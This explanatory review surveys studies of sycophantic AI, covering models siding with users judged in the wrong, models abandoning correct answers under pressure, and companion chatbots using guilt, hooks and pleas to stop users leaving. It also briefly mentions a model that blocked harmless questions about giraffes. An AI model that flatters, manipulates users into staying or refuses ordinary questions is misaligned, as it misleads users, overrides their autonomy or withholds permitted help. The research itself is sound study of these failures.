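*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how flattery affects people's judgement. The researchers began by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The news site The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

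In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher.

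The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds an experiment in which some participants believed that a human had written the reply. These participants trusted the source more, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Warning labels may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used the same measures of rightness and repair, labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its effect on them.

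These experiments compared a flattering model with one that called the person's behaviour morally unacceptable, so people's preference for the flattering one is hardly surprising. Without a neutral model, the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from the flattery and how much from the criticism. In the 800 real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right.

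In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, all unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The flattering model was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

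In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed their problems with the flattering model found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). This difference comes from an exploratory measure, and they spent no less time with other people.

Approval can also be nearly blind to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions, and separately had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions:

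| Instructions | Factual answers right after repeated pressure | Users' satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| None added | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree and validate | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the most reliable version, and they rated the ordinary model about as highly as one that ended up wrong more than nine times out of ten. But the policy topics had no right answers, so participants weren't rating the models on factual accuracy. The accuracy-first version may also have been less warm, and people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

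Flattery doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or what a taxpayer owes. Before some of the decisions, people chatted with an ordinary model, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what they were already inclined to do. Even so, compared with no chat, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chats to push people further apart.

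A version instructed to be more flattering lost this moderating effect. It made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary model did and apparently improved their accuracy less. Users also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again.

The studies are compatible if people like some validation but don't want more than current models already give. The subject probably matters too. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, while someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may mostly want sympathy. Approval is likely to be most misleading in cases like the quarrel, where users may never find out that the advice was bad.

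### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Continued use can be a misleading sign of a chatbot's value even when users aren't enjoying themselves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps whose chatbots act as friends or partners. They had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times in each of six apps. Five of the apps used guilt, pressure or the promise of something tempting to try to keep the user from leaving in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

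The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 people. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell and rated their intention to stop using such an app:

| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
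|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative tactic increased engagement, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity kept people reading after the hook, and anger made them write back to object. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many people replied just to be polite. A company that measured only time spent and messages sent would count all of this as success.

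A survey about quitting would at least pick up the effects of the grabbed arm and the plea not to leave, but it would miss those of the hook. The hook kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the neutral farewell without raising their intention to quit, although they did recognise it as more manipulative when asked directly. These quitting scores come from people who read one exchange with a fictional app, so they may not predict what long-term users would do.

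### Measures less exposed to flattery

People usually give a satisfaction rating before they know how the advice turned out. Measures of continued use also count people who stay out of curiosity or irritation, or who try the same request again after a refusal, as Kireyev found. Both measures become less reliable when a developer trains on them, because the training favours anything that raises the number.

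Task success is harder to fake than approval. Flattery can't make a wrong tax estimate correct, so Conlon and Schwardmann could separate people's accuracy from their confidence. But a task reveals only the faults that affect it. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people write emails, each with feedback from one of their four versions. An LLM judge compared the final emails without being told which version had been used, and found no significant difference in quality. A company that tested only email writing would have missed the sharp drop in accuracy under pressure.

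Asking people later should help, because by then they may have acted on the advice. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily for a similar reason. But delay alone isn't enough. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering model over the three weeks. Follow-up questions should therefore be about events, such as whether the quarrel is over, rather than what people think of the chatbot.

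Other people can also check the result. An examiner can mark the essay without knowing who or what helped, and the sister can say whether she got an apology. These checks are slow, and often intrusive when the problem is private, so developers will probably have to rely on small samples of volunteers.

### The risk of paternalism

If developers discount users' approval, they have to decide for themselves what is good for users, and they may decide badly. Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as the better outcome. That is reasonable when many strangers have judged someone to be in the wrong, but a person who constantly apologises to a bullying partner may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. Wanting to feel understood is also a good reason to talk to a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes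 users who could no longer trust ChatGPT's praise, but also people who credited its validation with improvements in their mental health.

A company could also use this argument to dismiss valid complaints. The customers who objected when Claude Fable 5 blocked questions about giraffes had a good case, and Anthropic would have been wrong to conclude that they didn't know what was good for them.

OpenAI responded by offering users more choice. It argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised several personalities and easier ways to adjust them. This works well for tone but less well for accuracy, because someone who picks a warm personality hasn't asked for wrong answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they didn't know what they were choosing. A label could better inform the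 choice, but the study of warning labels suggests that people can know about the flattery and still be swayed by it. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people the flattery harms, such as someone who never gets an apology because of it.

The least paternalistic standard is probably what users say they want when nobody is flattering them. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Training a model to keep to a correct answer may mean overriding a user's thumbs-down, but it respects the value that survey respondents mentioned most.

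### Opposite blind spots

Fable 5 did well in its safety tests but frustrated customers. The GPT-4o update had the opposite problem. It pleased the users who tried it, but OpenAI's safety tests didn't check whether the model could harm people by pleasing them. Users quickly notice when a model is useless, although such a model may score well on a harm benchmark. They are much worse at noticing that a pleasant answer has misled them, and a safety evaluation can detect this only if it includes a test for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the launch but had no test for it in its release process. The only warning about the update came from a few testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong.
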